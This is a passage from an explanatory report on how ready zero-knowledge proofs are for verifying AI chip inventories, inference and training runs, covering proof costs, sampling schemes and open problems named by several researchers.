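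Persistent failures should be rare, because a correctly made proof always passes. An inventory contains only whole numbers, so it avoids the small rounding differences that can appear when an AI workload is replayed on different hardware.

### How ready the technology is

People developing AI verification mostly regard zero-knowledge proofs as promising but immature. Cankaya's design records hashes of a data centre's network traffic and later checks random samples of it. In his "tentative plan A", each side supplies isolated computers that check the samples and compare their results. Zero-knowledge proofs are "tentative plan B", to be adopted "if and when they mature". Ansari reports that Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for training and suggested using a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

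These judgements are about proofs of what chips compute, which take far more computation than proofs about how many chips a state owns. Cankaya cites a measurement for zkLLM, which proves the outputs of language models. Proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on an A100, which could run the pass itself in about 0.2 seconds at peak speed.

Proving a training run is much harder still. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate about 90 constraints for each multiply-and-add step. The language model Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.9 × 10^25 such steps to train, so a proof of every step would need about 1.7 × 10^27 constraints, compared with 3.3 million for the table of 500 sites.

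The proposals all avoid proving every step of such a run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would check random samples, and Cankaya calculates that sampling may already make proofs about inference practical. In his example, an operator with 200,000 GPUs sets aside 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. The example assumes a model with 13 billion parameters, and a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes another shortcut, which is to prove that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation needed for that proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run.

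Emulating a chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains an open problem, according to Cankaya. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems for their training proofs. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the step that computes how to adjust a model's parameters, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated this, and that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

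An inventory proof avoids these problems because it consists of additions, comparisons and hashes, which existing proof systems already handle. It still lacks a published circuit that experts from both sides have tried to break. Writing a first version would probably take months, but the parties would also have to agree on the source code, the security settings and the ratings.
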